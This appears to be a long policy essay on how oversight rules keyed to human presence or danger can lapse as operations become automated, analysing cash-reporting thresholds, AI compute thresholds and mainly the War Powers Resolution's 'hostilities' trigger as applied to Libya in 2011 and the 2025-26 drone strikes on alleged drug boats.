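# When oversight rules keyed to human risk stop applying to automated operations

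## How a law decides when oversight applies

An oversight rule is a law that makes someone with power answer to someone else: a president to a legislature, a bank to a treasury, a company to a regulator. Almost all such rules apply only when a stated condition is met, and lawmakers tend to choose conditions that an outsider can check, such as a sum of money, a number of employees or the presence of a person. Many of these conditions depend on people. Government lawyers have read the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 American statute that limits unauthorized "hostilities", as depending partly on danger to American soldiers. Some laws on automated decisions apply only if no person took part. Several newer AI laws instead use the amount of computation that went into training a model. As machines take over work that used to require people on the spot, a condition that depends on people can stop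 being met even though the activity continues.

### The parts of an oversight rule

Cash reporting by American banks is a good example because it is simple. A financial institution must file a report with the Treasury when cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress.

The trigger is the condition that makes the law's duties apply, in this case more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The duty is to file a report. Someone must also decide whether the trigger is met, and someone must enforce the duty. Here the bank decides, by adding up related transactions under requirements that some banks told GAO were unclear. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network enforces the duty.

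A strict duty has no effect if the conditions that trigger it are never met, and who decides whether they are met can matter as much as how they are worded. An examiner can check a bank's decision by recounting its deposits, but other regulated parties leave much less evidence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn from experience with a New York AI rule that a policy may achieve little if the regulated party alone determines whether the policy applies to it. If such a party files nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it broke the rule or lawfully concluded that the rule did not apply.

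### Proxies and what they stand for

U.S. banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the Treasury to help investigators find drug trafficking, terrorism and fraud. A bank clerk cannot see these crimes but can count the cash, so the law uses the amount as a proxy. A proxy is something easy to observe that a law uses in place of its underlying concern, which is the harm, power or decision that lawmakers wanted overseen.

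A proxy never exactly matches the concern behind it. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which is a proxy for being responsible enough to drive. The limit is over-inclusive because it also covers people who do not raise the concern, such as careful fifteen-year-olds. It is also under-inclusive because it does not keep reckless adults off the road.

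Better drafting can reduce such misfits but cannot eliminate them. Schauer regards them as an unavoidable result of having rules at all. Following a rule as a rule means applying its terms even where they give the wrong result, and an official who instead acts on the rule's purpose in every case is treating it as a rule of thumb. So when an activity fully raises the concern behind an oversight law but lacks the proxy the law uses for that concern, an official who declares the activity outside the law may be reading the law correctly.

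Courts and agencies are generally more willing to exempt a case that a rule's words cover than to extend the rule to a case the words miss. Suppose a restaurant has a sign reading "No dogs allowed". A waiter who admits a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, while one who cites the sign to turn away a bear or a pig widens it. Schauer observes that widening the rule seems to assert more authority. Whoever wrote "dogs" may also have meant to allow pigs. Schauer adds that the contrast depends on whether it is worse for officials to use power wrongly or to wrongly fail to use it. That qualification has some force for rules that restrain governments, because a judge who reads such a rule broadly asserts power but also limits the government's.

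Why use proxies at all, then? Bommasani and colleagues pick out three practical properties of a measure: how early anyone can know it, how easily people can agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, shows the appeal. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. For an ordinary language model, engineers often estimate the total as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text):

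training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The thresholds in use or proposed have mostly been 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, since it needs the number for its own budget, and the data center's operator may also be able to check it. Test results are available only once the model exists, and effects on the public only after release. This timing limits what a law can demand, because it makes little sense to require care over training data if the developer finds out only after release that the requirement applied.

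The figure does not reflect how capable the model turned out to be, who uses it or for what. It also leaves out inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses when it answers or acts. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect proxies" because thresholds give weight to whatever can be measured. They also note that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. A model just below the cutoff may therefore be no safer than one just above it.

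### Rules and standards

A legislature can avoid proxies, or at least postpone them, by writing a standard, which is vaguer than a rule. In another of Schauer's examples, a rule allows a police officer to ticket only drivers who exceed fifty-five miles per hour. The officer measures speed and has no say over which speeds are dangerous. Under a standard, such as an instruction to "ensure safe driving", the same officer must judge what safety requires on a particular road in particular weather.

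Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a judge or other adjudicator decides the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply. They are worth that work where the same conduct recurs constantly, as with the disposal of dry-cleaning fluid, which thousands of small shops have to get right and few could research for themselves. Standards work better where each case is unusual. On this reasoning, one would expect a numerical threshold for cash deposits and a looser standard for wars, and Congress did leave "hostilities" undefined.

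Kaplow notes that uncertainty can be useful in areas such as tax evasion, where precision in advance can help people escape the law. A standard may therefore be harder to get around than a rule, but its meaning depends on whoever interprets it. Kaplow also describes how precedents, and even an agency's public statements, gradually turn a standard into something like a rule. This can give a vague trigger a precise and narrow meaning without any legislature voting for it.

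### Three ways a trigger stops working

A legal trigger for oversight can stop working as intended because people change their conduct, officials interpret it differently, or circumstances change while conduct and interpretation stay the same.

Substitution means reaching the same result in a way that does not meet the law's trigger. Tobacco taxes are a clear example. In 2009 Congress raised the federal tax on roll-your-own tobacco well above the tax on pipe tobacco. The two products are very similar, and the tax code distinguishes them largely by packaging, labeling and how sellers offer them. According to GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025), roll-your-own tobacco fell from about 78 percent of the two products' combined market in fiscal 2008 to 5 percent in fiscal 2024. One expert told the auditors that the relabeling seemed to happen "overnight". Small cigars also gave way to "large" ones, which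 can look much the same and qualify as large if they weigh more than three pounds per thousand. Congress had not closed either gap by July 2025, despite repeated recommendations.

Narrowing by interpretation means reading a trigger's words so that an existing activity no longer meets them. The Endangered Species Act forbids people to "take" protected animals, which includes harming them. On July 14, 2026, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service (2026) rescinded their regulatory definition of "harm", which had included habitat modification since 1975 (Simpson, 2026, *Feds Repeal Regulatory Definition of "Harm" Under Endangered Species Act*). The agencies now read the ban as not covering habitat modification, although neither the Act nor the business of clearing forests has changed. Opponents filed three lawsuits within days (National Law Review, 2026, *Habitat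 Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act*).

Drift is a change in the world that weakens the link between a proxy and the underlying concern, without anyone trying to evade the rule. Galvin and Hacker (2020) stress in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* that drift changes a rule's effects but not the rule or its interpretation. For example, the Treasury set the cash-reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation; the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880. The threshold now catches many transactions that nobody in 1972 would have thought large. GAO calculates that if the threshold had kept pace with inflation, banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies using the Treasury's portal opened only about 5.4 percent of the reports filed from 2014 through 2023. In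 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department might raise the threshold, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

Inflation has made the cash rule cover too much. It has the opposite effect on a minimum wage that nobody raises, which protects workers less each year. This kind of drift soon stops being accidental. Galvin and Hacker point out that the people who gain from it have every reason to block an update, and that in the American system blocking a law is far easier than passing one. Lawmakers who foresee this therefore try to write automatic adjustments into the law, such as a link to inflation.

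Substitution and drift can be hard to tell apart. E-cigarettes went on sale in 2007, and the federal tobacco tax does not cover them. A smoker who switches to avoid the tax is substituting, but if millions switch because they prefer vaping, that looks more like drift. The government loses the tax revenue in both cases, though according to GAO it is unclear whether e-cigarettes do replace ordinary ones. The distinction matters mostly for the remedy, since a clause against deliberate evasion does not affect people who switch for other reasons. Armed forces may likewise buy drones because they can stay in the air for a day at a time, and their operations may then no longer meet a legal trigger, even though nobody planned it.

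### Taking the human out, and putting one in

Remote warfare is a state's use of force through drones, missiles, cyber tools, contractors or partner forces, with few or none of its own soldiers near the target. It is not always unmanned, and contractors and allied troops can die in large numbers while the state that pays or directs them loses none of its own soldiers.

A law can make oversight depend on whether a person is at risk or on whether a person makes the decisions, and these are separate questions. Under remote control, a pilot in another country watches a camera feed, chooses a target and fires, so a person still decides but does so from a distance. An autonomous system, once switched on, carries out some steps without a person choosing each of them. A single aircraft can combine remote control and autonomy by flying itself to an area and then waiting for a distant operator to pick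 the target. Autonomy does not require distance, however. An automatic gun on a warship can select and fire at an incoming missile while a full crew is on board and in danger.

Some laws apply only when a human is present, as limits on truck drivers' hours do. Others apply only when no human is present, as a special permit for trucks that run with nobody in charge would. The first kind stops applying if the operator removes the human, and the second if the operator adds one, though a token human may be enough. This token role is usually nominal human review, in which a person formally signs off on an automated output without the time, information or authority to change it.

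Escaping a law by removing a person is much harder than escaping one by adding a person. To remove the driver, a trucking company needs a machine that can drive. Until one exists, the presence trigger is quite safe, because the work cannot go on without the person whose presence triggers the law. The trigger may work for decades and then fail within a few years. Adding a person to the cab costs one salary and requires no invention, so companies can avoid an absence trigger from the day it takes effect. An absence trigger is also harder to enforce. An inspector can see whether someone is in the seat, but has to judge whether that person could have intervened or ever really considered it. Lawmakers who respond by requiring "meaningful" involvement replace a rule with a standard, which raises the question of who interprets it.

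Both lapses leave the law under-inclusive, which courts and agencies are slower to correct than over-inclusiveness. Both can also occur in the same operation. For example, an operator thousands of miles away might glance at each target a drone proposes for a few seconds before approving it. Neither a law that applies when soldiers are in danger nor one that applies when no human takes part would cover the strike.

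Some lapses, however, do no harm. Limits on driving hours exist because tired drivers crash. A driverless truck has no one to get tired, so if fatigue was the lawmakers' only concern, the rule can lapse with no loss. If they also wanted to keep heavy trucks off the road at night, that concern remains and the rule no longer addresses it. Whether the War Powers Resolution should apply to a war fought by drones likewise depends on its purpose. If Congress meant in 1973 to protect American soldiers, such a war may properly fall outside the statute. If Congress meant to share in the decision to use force, the absence of soldiers makes very little difference.

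## Whether "hostilities" means danger to American forces

Congress enacted the War Powers Resolution in November 1973, over President Nixon's veto, as the war in Vietnam was ending. Its purpose clause, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, is meant to ensure that the "collective judgment of both the Congress and the President" applies to sending American forces into hostilities and to their continued use there. The clause doesn't mention casualties or define "hostilities". For fifty years, executive branch lawyers have interpreted the term largely by how much danger American forces face. In 2025, the Trump administration reportedly gave this interpretation as its reason for continuing a campaign of air strikes past the statute's deadline.

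### The three triggers and the 60-day clock

When Congress has not declared war, section 4(a) requires the president to send it a written report within 48 hours of introducing American forces:

1. into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent;
2. into another country's land, airspace or waters with combat equipment, unless they go only for supply, replacement, repair or training; or
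3. in numbers that substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign nation.

The president must set out the circumstances, the legal authority for the action, and its expected scope and duration.

Only the hostilities trigger starts the automatic 60-day clock in section 5(b). The clock runs from the day the president submits a hostilities report or the day the report was due, whichever comes first, so a president cannot lawfully avoid it by not filing a report. After 60 days, the president must end the operation unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the operation, or extended the deadline by law, or is unable to meet because of an armed attack on the United States.

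That default has mattered more since 1983. Section 5(c) also let Congress order forces out by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president cannot veto, but that year the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that legislative vetoes of this kind are unconstitutional. Lawyers now widely regard section 5(c) as invalid, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, a critical essay by a former State Department official. Congress now has to use a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The clock still requires no vote, but Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to vote to end an operation against a president's wishes.

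None of the three triggers mentions danger to soldiers, though the U.S. Code text mentions harm to American forces elsewhere. Section 2(c) lists an attack on the armed forces among the emergencies in which a president may send troops into hostilities without Congress's approval. Section 5(b) allows up to 30 extra days if the safety of the forces requires their continued use during a prompt withdrawal. Danger can therefore extend the time limit, but it doesn't determine whether the period starts. A lawyer could argue from the extension that Congress assumed troops would be in danger whenever the limit applied. Another could answer that Congress knew how to write about the safety of troops and left it out of the triggers. The second argument follows the more usual way of reading statutes, but neither is decisive.

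### How danger entered the definition

The danger test began with a letter that Monroe Leigh, the State Department's legal adviser, and Martin Hoffmann, the Defense Department's general counsel, sent to a House subcommittee on June 5, 1975. That spring, American forces had helped evacuate people from Danang, Phnom Penh and Saigon, and then fought to recover the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized. The subcommittee was examining whether President Ford had complied with the new War Powers Resolution, and had invited the executive branch to explain how it interpreted "hostilities".

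Leigh and Hoffmann's working definition of "hostilities", as Koh recounts in *Libya and War Powers* (2011), covered American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy forces. Imminent hostilities meant a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. Leigh and Hoffmann did not offer the definition as complete, because they thought the term could be defined only in light of an actual set of facts.

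Much of the later argument depends on the word "exchanges". An exchange of fire needs two sides, so a bombardment in which the other side cannot return fire is not one. The two lawyers probably did not mean to settle that case. The subcommittee was considering episodes in which Americans had come within range of somebody else's guns, and the practical question was how much shooting at them would start the clock.

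Later officials built on the letter. In 1980 the Justice Department endorsed its analysis and wrote that the Resolution was mainly concerned with "full military engagements", which need not include sporadic attacks on forces stationed abroad. A State Department official wrote in 1988 that whether hostilities existed depended on the facts about the threat to American forces at the time. Another wrote in 1993 that "intermittent military engagements" did not require withdrawal. Congress did not vote for any of these interpretations. The sequence fits well with Kaplow's account of how precedents turn a standard into something like a rule.

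Until 2011 the executive mostly used these readings to deny that soldiers who were plainly in danger were in hostilities. In Lebanon in the early 1980s, attackers killed four American marines and wounded several dozen, but the Reagan administration argued that the roughly 1,600 marines there were not in hostilities. It did not acknowledge hostilities in Grenada either, where nearly twenty Americans died. More than two dozen American soldiers died in ground combat in Somalia in 1993, but the Clinton administration did not find that the 60-day rule applied. Executive lawyers who believed that the statute existed to protect soldiers should easily have concluded that it applied in all three cases.

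### Koh's argument about Libya

American forces joined an international campaign against Muammar Qadhafi's government in March 2011, and President Obama reported the operation to Congress within 48 hours. On April 4 the United States handed command to NATO and moved into a supporting role, mostly refueling and intelligence. American aircraft still attacked air defenses, and Predator drones struck selected targets. Congress had not authorized the operation by May 20, the sixtieth day after the report, but it continued.

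Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, defended the decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on June 28.

- "Hostilities" has no fixed meaning. Congress left it undefined on purpose, so the practice of the two branches has to supply the meaning.
- In that practice, going back to the 1975 letter, the 60-day rule is for full military engagements and not for more limited ones.
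- The Libya operation was limited in four respects at once: its mission, the exposure of American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means.
- The wording and purpose of the statute also point to the safety of American forces as its main concern.
- So the operation was not the kind of hostilities to which the 60-day clock applies.

Koh relied mainly on the four limits. The mission was limited because Americans were supporting a NATO operation under a United Nations resolution to protect civilians. Exposure was limited because there had been no American casualties, no ground troops and no active exchanges of fire. For similar reasons, he saw no significant chance of escalation into a wider conflict with a large ground presence or major casualties. To show that the means were limited, he compared Libya with Kosovo in 1999, where NATO flew more than 14,000 strike sorties in 78 days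 and the United States delivered over 23,000 weapons. The American munitions dropped on Libya after the handover were a tiny fraction of that number.

These four limits overlap. Koh measured escalation partly by the chance of American casualties and ground deployments, which is also most of what he meant by exposure. An air operation easily meets both limits, so the absence of soldiers counts twice. His precedents are also hard to reconcile with his account of the statute's purpose. He cited Lebanon, Grenada and Somalia to show that administrations had found no hostilities in far bloodier situations than Libya. That comparison is fair, but combined with the Libya argument it means that the absence of danger can keep the clock from starting while the deaths of marines need not start it, so danger to soldiers matters only when it helps the president.

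Koh also made a narrower argument from the statute's wording. The pullout rule depends on the "introduction" of armed forces "into hostilities", which he thought suggested a focus on the dangers soldiers face when a president sends them into threatening circumstances. He contrasted this with section 5(c), which covers forces "engaged in hostilities". It is natural to speak of introducing people into a danger that already exists, and a little strained to say that a drone crew has been introduced into a fight that consists entirely of its own missile strikes.

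But the drafters wrote about more than the "introduction" of forces. The purpose clause also covers their "continued use", and section 5(b) orders the president to terminate "any use" of the forces in question. The contrast with section 5(c) also weakens later officials' claim that there were no hostilities. If forces can be engaged in hostilities without having been introduced into them, then one-sided strikes may well be hostilities. Koh's point would show only that such strikes do not start the clock, which is not enough for an administration that denies there are any hostilities.

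Administrations have also argued, according to the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, that forces already in an area when fighting began were never "introduced" into it. On that reading, the clock need not start even for soldiers under fire, which is hard to reconcile with a statute about protecting them.

Koh presented Libya as an unusual combination of facts. He told the senators that the administration might have reached a different legal conclusion "had any of these elements been absent" or present in different degrees. He also denied advocating a theory indifferent to the loss of non-American lives, arguing that the greatest threat to Libyan civilians came from Qadhafi.

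Even on those terms, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch generally treats as binding, disagreed with Koh. In Congress, he could cite leaders of both parties. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, thought the statute did not apply to Libya, and John Kerry, who chaired the committee, pointed out that nobody was shooting at Americans. But John Boehner, the House speaker, whom Koh also cited in support, wrote to Obama that continuing without authorization would violate the Resolution. The committee itself approved language under which the Libya operations, expressly including "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles", constituted hostilities. That language did not become law, but it makes it hard to describe the Libya reading as one the two branches had worked out together.

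### From four limits to one

On September 2, 2025, the American military began killing people on boats in the Caribbean that the administration accused of carrying drugs. It later extended the strikes to the eastern Pacific. In *Opinion & Order*, a ruling in a case about the campaign's legal basis, federal judge Engelmayer (2026) writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order for the campaign reportedly did not require forces to identify anyone on board before attacking. The White House reported the first strike to Congress on September 4, and the sixtieth day after that report was November 3. By November 2, the administration had disclosed 15 strikes and 65 deaths, and Congress had not authorized any of the strikes.

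As the deadline approached, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel reportedly told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official, speaking anonymously to the *Washington Post*, defended this position by saying that even on its broadest reading, the Resolution applied to "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". The military carried out most of the strikes with unmanned aircraft launched from ships in international waters, too far away for anyone on the targeted boats to endanger an American.

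Koh's four limits apply very differently to this campaign.

| Limit | Libya after April 4, 2011 | The boat strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Support for allies who flew most of the strike sorties | American forces carry out the strikes themselves |
| Exposure | No casualties or ground troops, though some crews flew over Libya | Mostly drones, out of reach of the people on the boats |
| Escalation | Koh saw no significant chance of a wider war | Disputed from the start, because of the confrontation with Venezuela |
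| Means | Few munitions compared with Kosovo | Few munitions, but lethal force is the whole operation |

Of Koh's factors, only the limited exposure of American forces clearly favors the administration. It could also make a case on means, since the strikes are few and small compared with any bombing campaign. The mission is not a supporting one. Just Security warned in November 2025 that the White House was positioning itself for possible military action against Venezuela, and by mid-January 2026 American forces had attacked the country and removed its president, Nicolás Maduro. The government may regard that attack as a separate operation, but it makes it harder to claim that the risk of escalation is low. The boat strikes are therefore among the cases where Koh allowed that the answer might be different.

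The official's statement avoids this difficulty because it relies almost entirely on one of the four considerations. An anonymous remark to a newspaper is not a legal opinion, and government lawyers may have a fuller argument in private. But under the position as stated, an operation's size, length and death toll don't matter, so a thousand such strikes would no more count as hostilities than one would. The argument covers most uses of force against people who cannot hit back. It would not obviously excuse a war against a country that can, such as the sustained strikes on Iran that Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, dates from February 28, 2026.

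The reported test also makes the trigger depend on the choice of equipment. If a boat's crew has rifles, a helicopter attacking from close by puts its own crew in danger, so the attack could count toward hostilities, but a drone strike that kills the same people from beyond rifle range would not. A president who wanted to avoid the clock could order the drone strike, which would be a clear case of substitution. Nobody need have chosen drones for this reason, since the military has many others, and the administration could have adopted its new account of the strikes between September and November even if the strikes themselves had not changed. The lapse looks mainly like narrowing by interpretation, and it makes later substitution easy.

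### Testing the danger test against the record

The official's claim about how people have understood the Resolution "at its broadest" can be checked against the House committee's report on its bill. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *War powers resolution of 1973* (1973) explains that the drafters used "hostilities" instead of "armed conflict" because they considered it "somewhat broader in scope". The word covered fighting that had begun, and also "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" but where there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. That is broader than the exchange of fire in the 1975 letter.

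Koh replied that the committee gave no clear direction on what either term meant. One can add that a "confrontation" suggests two sides able to hurt each other, and that the committee was extending "hostilities" to the period before the shooting starts. It did not discuss attacks in which only one side can shoot. Still, it would be odd if a standoff at sea counted as hostilities but sinking the other vessel from a safe distance did not.

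The administration also maintains that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and it uses this position to justify the killings in the boat campaign. If "hostilities" is the broader term, an armed conflict without hostilities should be impossible. A government lawyer could answer that the two terms need not match, because "armed conflict" comes from international law and "hostilities" from an American statute. That answer may avoid a flat contradiction, but the government would still be claiming wartime powers to kill while denying that the fighting is serious enough for the statute on wartime decisions to apply.

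Congress passed the Resolution with an air war in view, so a reading that confines it to ground troops cannot be right. In 1973 Nixon was bombing Cambodia in a campaign whose legality was in dispute, and Congress was trying to end it by cutting off funds. Clement Zablocki, a principal architect of the Resolution in the House, later said the executive's arrogance in taking the attitude that "We'll bomb Cambodia as long as we desire" had helped the legislation along. But the example supports critics less than they would like, because the American bombers carried crews who could in principle be shot down. It cannot show what Congress would have thought of an attack with no American anywhere near it, because hardly anyone in 1973 had to consider one.

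Presidents did have to consider it later. Just Security and FCNL both point to reports that presidents sent to Congress after stand-off strikes, meaning attacks from beyond the target's reach:

- in 1998, after the Clinton administration fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan;
- in 2016, after the Obama administration struck radar sites of the Houthi movement in Yemen;
- in 2017 and 2018, after the first Trump administration struck Syrian government targets.

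These reports are puzzling if the Resolution was always about putting Americans in danger. The executive has a decent answer, at least for the earliest: presidents usually report without conceding which trigger they have met. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* counts 92 reports submitted by presidents between 1975 and October 2001, and only the one on the *Mayaguez* cited the hostilities trigger. Clinton's 1998 report therefore did not formally admit that a missile strike was hostilities, and critics overstate their case when they treat it as an admission.

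The 1998 report still gives the critics some support. Cruise missiles launched from ships at sea do not put combat-equipped troops into a foreign country or enlarge a force already there, so if the statute required the report at all, the hostilities trigger was the obvious reason. The president could say that he reported out of courtesy, and doing so had little consequence, because a raid that is over within days never reaches day 60. The *Mayaguez* operation was likewise over by the time Ford reported it. These reports are decent evidence that administrations did not regard danger to Americans as essential to hostilities, but weaker evidence of what they would have argued on the sixty-first day of a campaign.

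The report of September 4, 2025, is more relevant. Just Security treats it as a hostilities report and as an implicit admission by the Trump administration. The boats were in international waters, so the triggers for entering a foreign country or reinforcing troops there fit badly. The White House could again say it reported out of caution. But this report came at the start of a campaign, when the deadline mattered, and the administration's contrary view became public only days before that deadline. The timing does not prove the view wrong, but it suggests that the view was not the settled understanding the anonymous official described.

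In 2019 Congress passed a resolution on Yemen that defined hostilities to include refueling other countries' aircraft in flight, according to FCNL. In 2020 it passed another that treated the drone killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani as hostilities. Trump vetoed both, so neither has the force of law, and the views of lawmakers in 2020 are poor evidence of what those in 1973 intended. Iran also responded to the killing by firing missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, so a defender of the danger test can agree that it was hostilities because it put Americans at risk. The case does show that a drone's distance from its target is a bad measure of danger, since the people exposed may be somewhere else.

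A law that did take effect, passed by Congress in December 2023, may be more useful. It requires a separate report, including combatant and civilian casualties, within 48 hours of any incident in which American forces "are involved in an attack or hostilities, whether in an offensive or defensive ...". Because the law covers attacks as well as hostilities, on its face it applies to drone strikes on boats even if they put no American in danger. But it is not part of the War Powers Resolution and does not start the resolution's 60-day clock. Its wording could even help the executive, since a lawyer might argue that Congress would not have written "attack or hostilities" unless some attacks were not hostilities. The more natural explanation is that Congress added "attack" to avoid the fifty-year argument over what "hostilities" means.

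### The executive's best replies

Presidents can point out that the vagueness was deliberate. In 1971 Senator Jacob Javits, one of the bill's main sponsors, said it accepted a body of experience and precedent without trying to define it. Two years later, when a questioner at a House hearing suggested that "hostilities" was a fuzzy term, Javits agreed and added that "that decision would be for the President to make". Koh quotes this exchange, along with a federal court's conclusion that Congress had deliberately left out fixed legal standards. If a main sponsor expected presidents to decide when the law applied, complaints that they do so are weaker.

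But Koh used the vagueness to argue against applying the statute mechanically, without regard to circumstances. A test that looks only at whether the enemy can reach an American is just as mechanical, because it replaces a judgment about the whole situation with one fact, with a result that suits the person judging. The court that Koh cited also described hostilities as a matter for political decisions by both the president and Congress. If practice between the branches gives the word its meaning, that practice includes the 1975 letter, the Senate committee's answer on Libya, and the resolutions of 2019 and 2020.

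The better reply is that remote strikes do not entangle American forces in a war. Koh argued that the 1973 Congress feared both harm to American forces and a president committing them to a conflict from which they could not easily be withdrawn. He cited a court that described the Resolution as a response to Vietnam, where a president could build up American involvement gradually until Congress faced a full-scale war it was practically powerless to stop. Once hundreds of thousands of troops are in the field, cutting off their funding or ordering them home at short notice may endanger them. Congress can end a drone campaign on any day without stranding soldiers. On this view, the clock exists to make Congress decide while it can still withdraw safely, and remote strikes leave that option open.

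This argument has some merit, and it explains why soldiers on the ground seemed so important to people who had just lived through Vietnam. But Congress's ability to stop a campaign doesn't mean that it agreed to it. The purpose clause covers the continued use of forces as well as their introduction, and a campaign with so few losses on its own side can continue for a very long time. In one respect the trap is worse than before, because since *Chadha* Congress can easily end a drone campaign only if it has enough votes to override a veto.

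In the autumn of 2025, the Senate voted down a joint resolution to block further Caribbean strikes. Under section 5(b), a president needs specific authorization to continue, and a failed attempt to stop an operation does not provide it. A defender of the campaign could read the vote as acquiescence, but that would reverse the clock's default, which is that an operation ends unless Congress authorizes it. Just Security notes that the fast-track procedures for bringing such resolutions to a vote also depend on the word "hostilities", so an administration could next argue that Congress has ordered the removal of forces from hostilities that do not exist.

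### The campaign today and the unpublished opinion

The strikes were still going on more than a year after the sixtieth day. An attack on November 30, 2026, was the 73rd that the military had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Another on December 5, apparently the 74th, killed two people and brought the death toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). News agencies' counts differ slightly, with the Associated Press reporting at least 246 dead after the November 30 strike and UPI at least 249.

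The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued its legal opinion on the strikes on September 5, 2025, three days after the first attack. Members of Congress have been able to read the opinion, but the department has not published it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued for its release. On September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled that the government had adopted the opinion as its working law on the strikes, which defeated two of the government's grounds for secrecy. He also held that the privilege for presidential communications might still protect all of it, unless officials had circulated it too widely, and he ordered the government to tell him who had seen it. The government asked him to withdraw that order, but he refused on October 27 and called its arguments baseless. The ACLU's case record, *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's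 Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, runs to November 18 and lists neither a release nor a final ruling.

*Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the department published a redacted opinion on January 13, 2026, but that opinion concerns the operation against Maduro. The boat memo might not explain the administration's reading of "hostilities" either. It predates the reported position by about two months, and the ACLU's description of it, drawn from press accounts, concerns the claim of an armed conflict with cartels and protection from prosecution for participants. For now, the public case for ignoring the 60-day clock consists of newspaper reports of a private briefing and an anonymous official's remarks. Courts have generally declined to decide such disputes.

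## Force used without deploying troops

A president could concede that an attack amounts to hostilities and still argue that the War Powers Resolution does not cover it. All three triggers in section 4(a) require that "United States Armed Forces are introduced" into hostilities, into a foreign country, or in numbers that enlarge a force already abroad. If "armed forces" means soldiers and "introduced" means sent somewhere, a president may be able to fight with machines, software, hired civilians or another country's army without reporting it.

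### People, equipment or an organization

Jensen (2014) argues in *Future War and the War Powers Resolution* that "armed forces" in the statute means people and not their equipment. He wants Congress to amend the law because he expects presidents to use new weapons without ever triggering its requirements.

Jensen starts from section 8(c) of the War Powers Resolution, under which the "introduction" of armed forces includes assigning "members of such armed forces" to command, coordinate, move with or accompany foreign troops who are fighting or about to fight, and only people can be members. He then turns to the 1973 congressional debates. Representative Frank Annunzio wanted Americans to know when "their sons" would be sent into hostilities, and others spoke of "troops". Senator Javits agreed with a colleague that the bill covered troops sent into a country at war even if they were first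 given another job, such as guarding an air base. Jensen also points to later practice, including President Obama's argument in defense of the Libya operation that he had put no troops on the ground.

The debates prove less than Jensen thinks. In 1973 "troops" was the ordinary word for what a president sends to war, and no war could be fought without them. A congressman who used the word had not considered unmanned war, so it doesn't show that he meant to exclude it. In the same sentence, Annunzio also complained that Vietnam had become the country's longest war for a purpose "still not clearly understood", which is an objection to how the country had made the decision to fight.

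Jensen raises two objections to his own reading in a footnote. The first is that a 1966 agreement with South Korea defined "members of the United States armed forces" separately from the forces themselves, so American officials knew how to mark the difference. Section 8(c) also uses both phrases, which suggests that "armed forces" alone means something wider. The second is that the statute requires no report on some deployments that are not aimed at starting hostilities, which suggests that Congress wanted to protect its power to declare war and not only to keep soldiers safe. Jensen thinks the rest of the evidence outweighs both objections.

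The wording of the second trigger also poses a problem for Jensen's reading. It exempts deployments solely for the "supply, replacement, repair, or training of such forces". Jensen concedes that "repair" could imply equipment, since armies don't repair soldiers. "Training" fits soldiers but not equipment, so the phrase makes most sense if "such forces" are soldiers together with their ships, aircraft and weapons.

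A third possibility is that "armed forces" refers to organizations, which act through whatever they use. The part of the U.S. Code that governs the military defines the term by listing the services, which are the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Coast Guard and, since Jensen wrote, the Space Force. Jensen finds this definition unhelpful because it does not separate personnel from equipment, but it may be helpful for that very reason. If the Air Force destroys a building with a drone, most people would say that the Air Force attacked the building, without asking whether the drone counts as a member of the Air Force. Congress did not write this definition into the War Powers Resolution, so it isn't binding there, but it is still good evidence of what the words ordinarily mean in American law.

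### A hundred drones, a row of sentries and Stuxnet

In one of Jensen's cases, insurgents threaten to overthrow a government allied with the United States, and the president sends 100 armed drones to stop them. Pilots in Nevada fly the drones, which are launched and maintained at an airport in a neighboring country, and no American enters the allied country. Jensen concludes that under the executive's current approach, the attack would not trigger the War Powers Resolution, however destructive it was.

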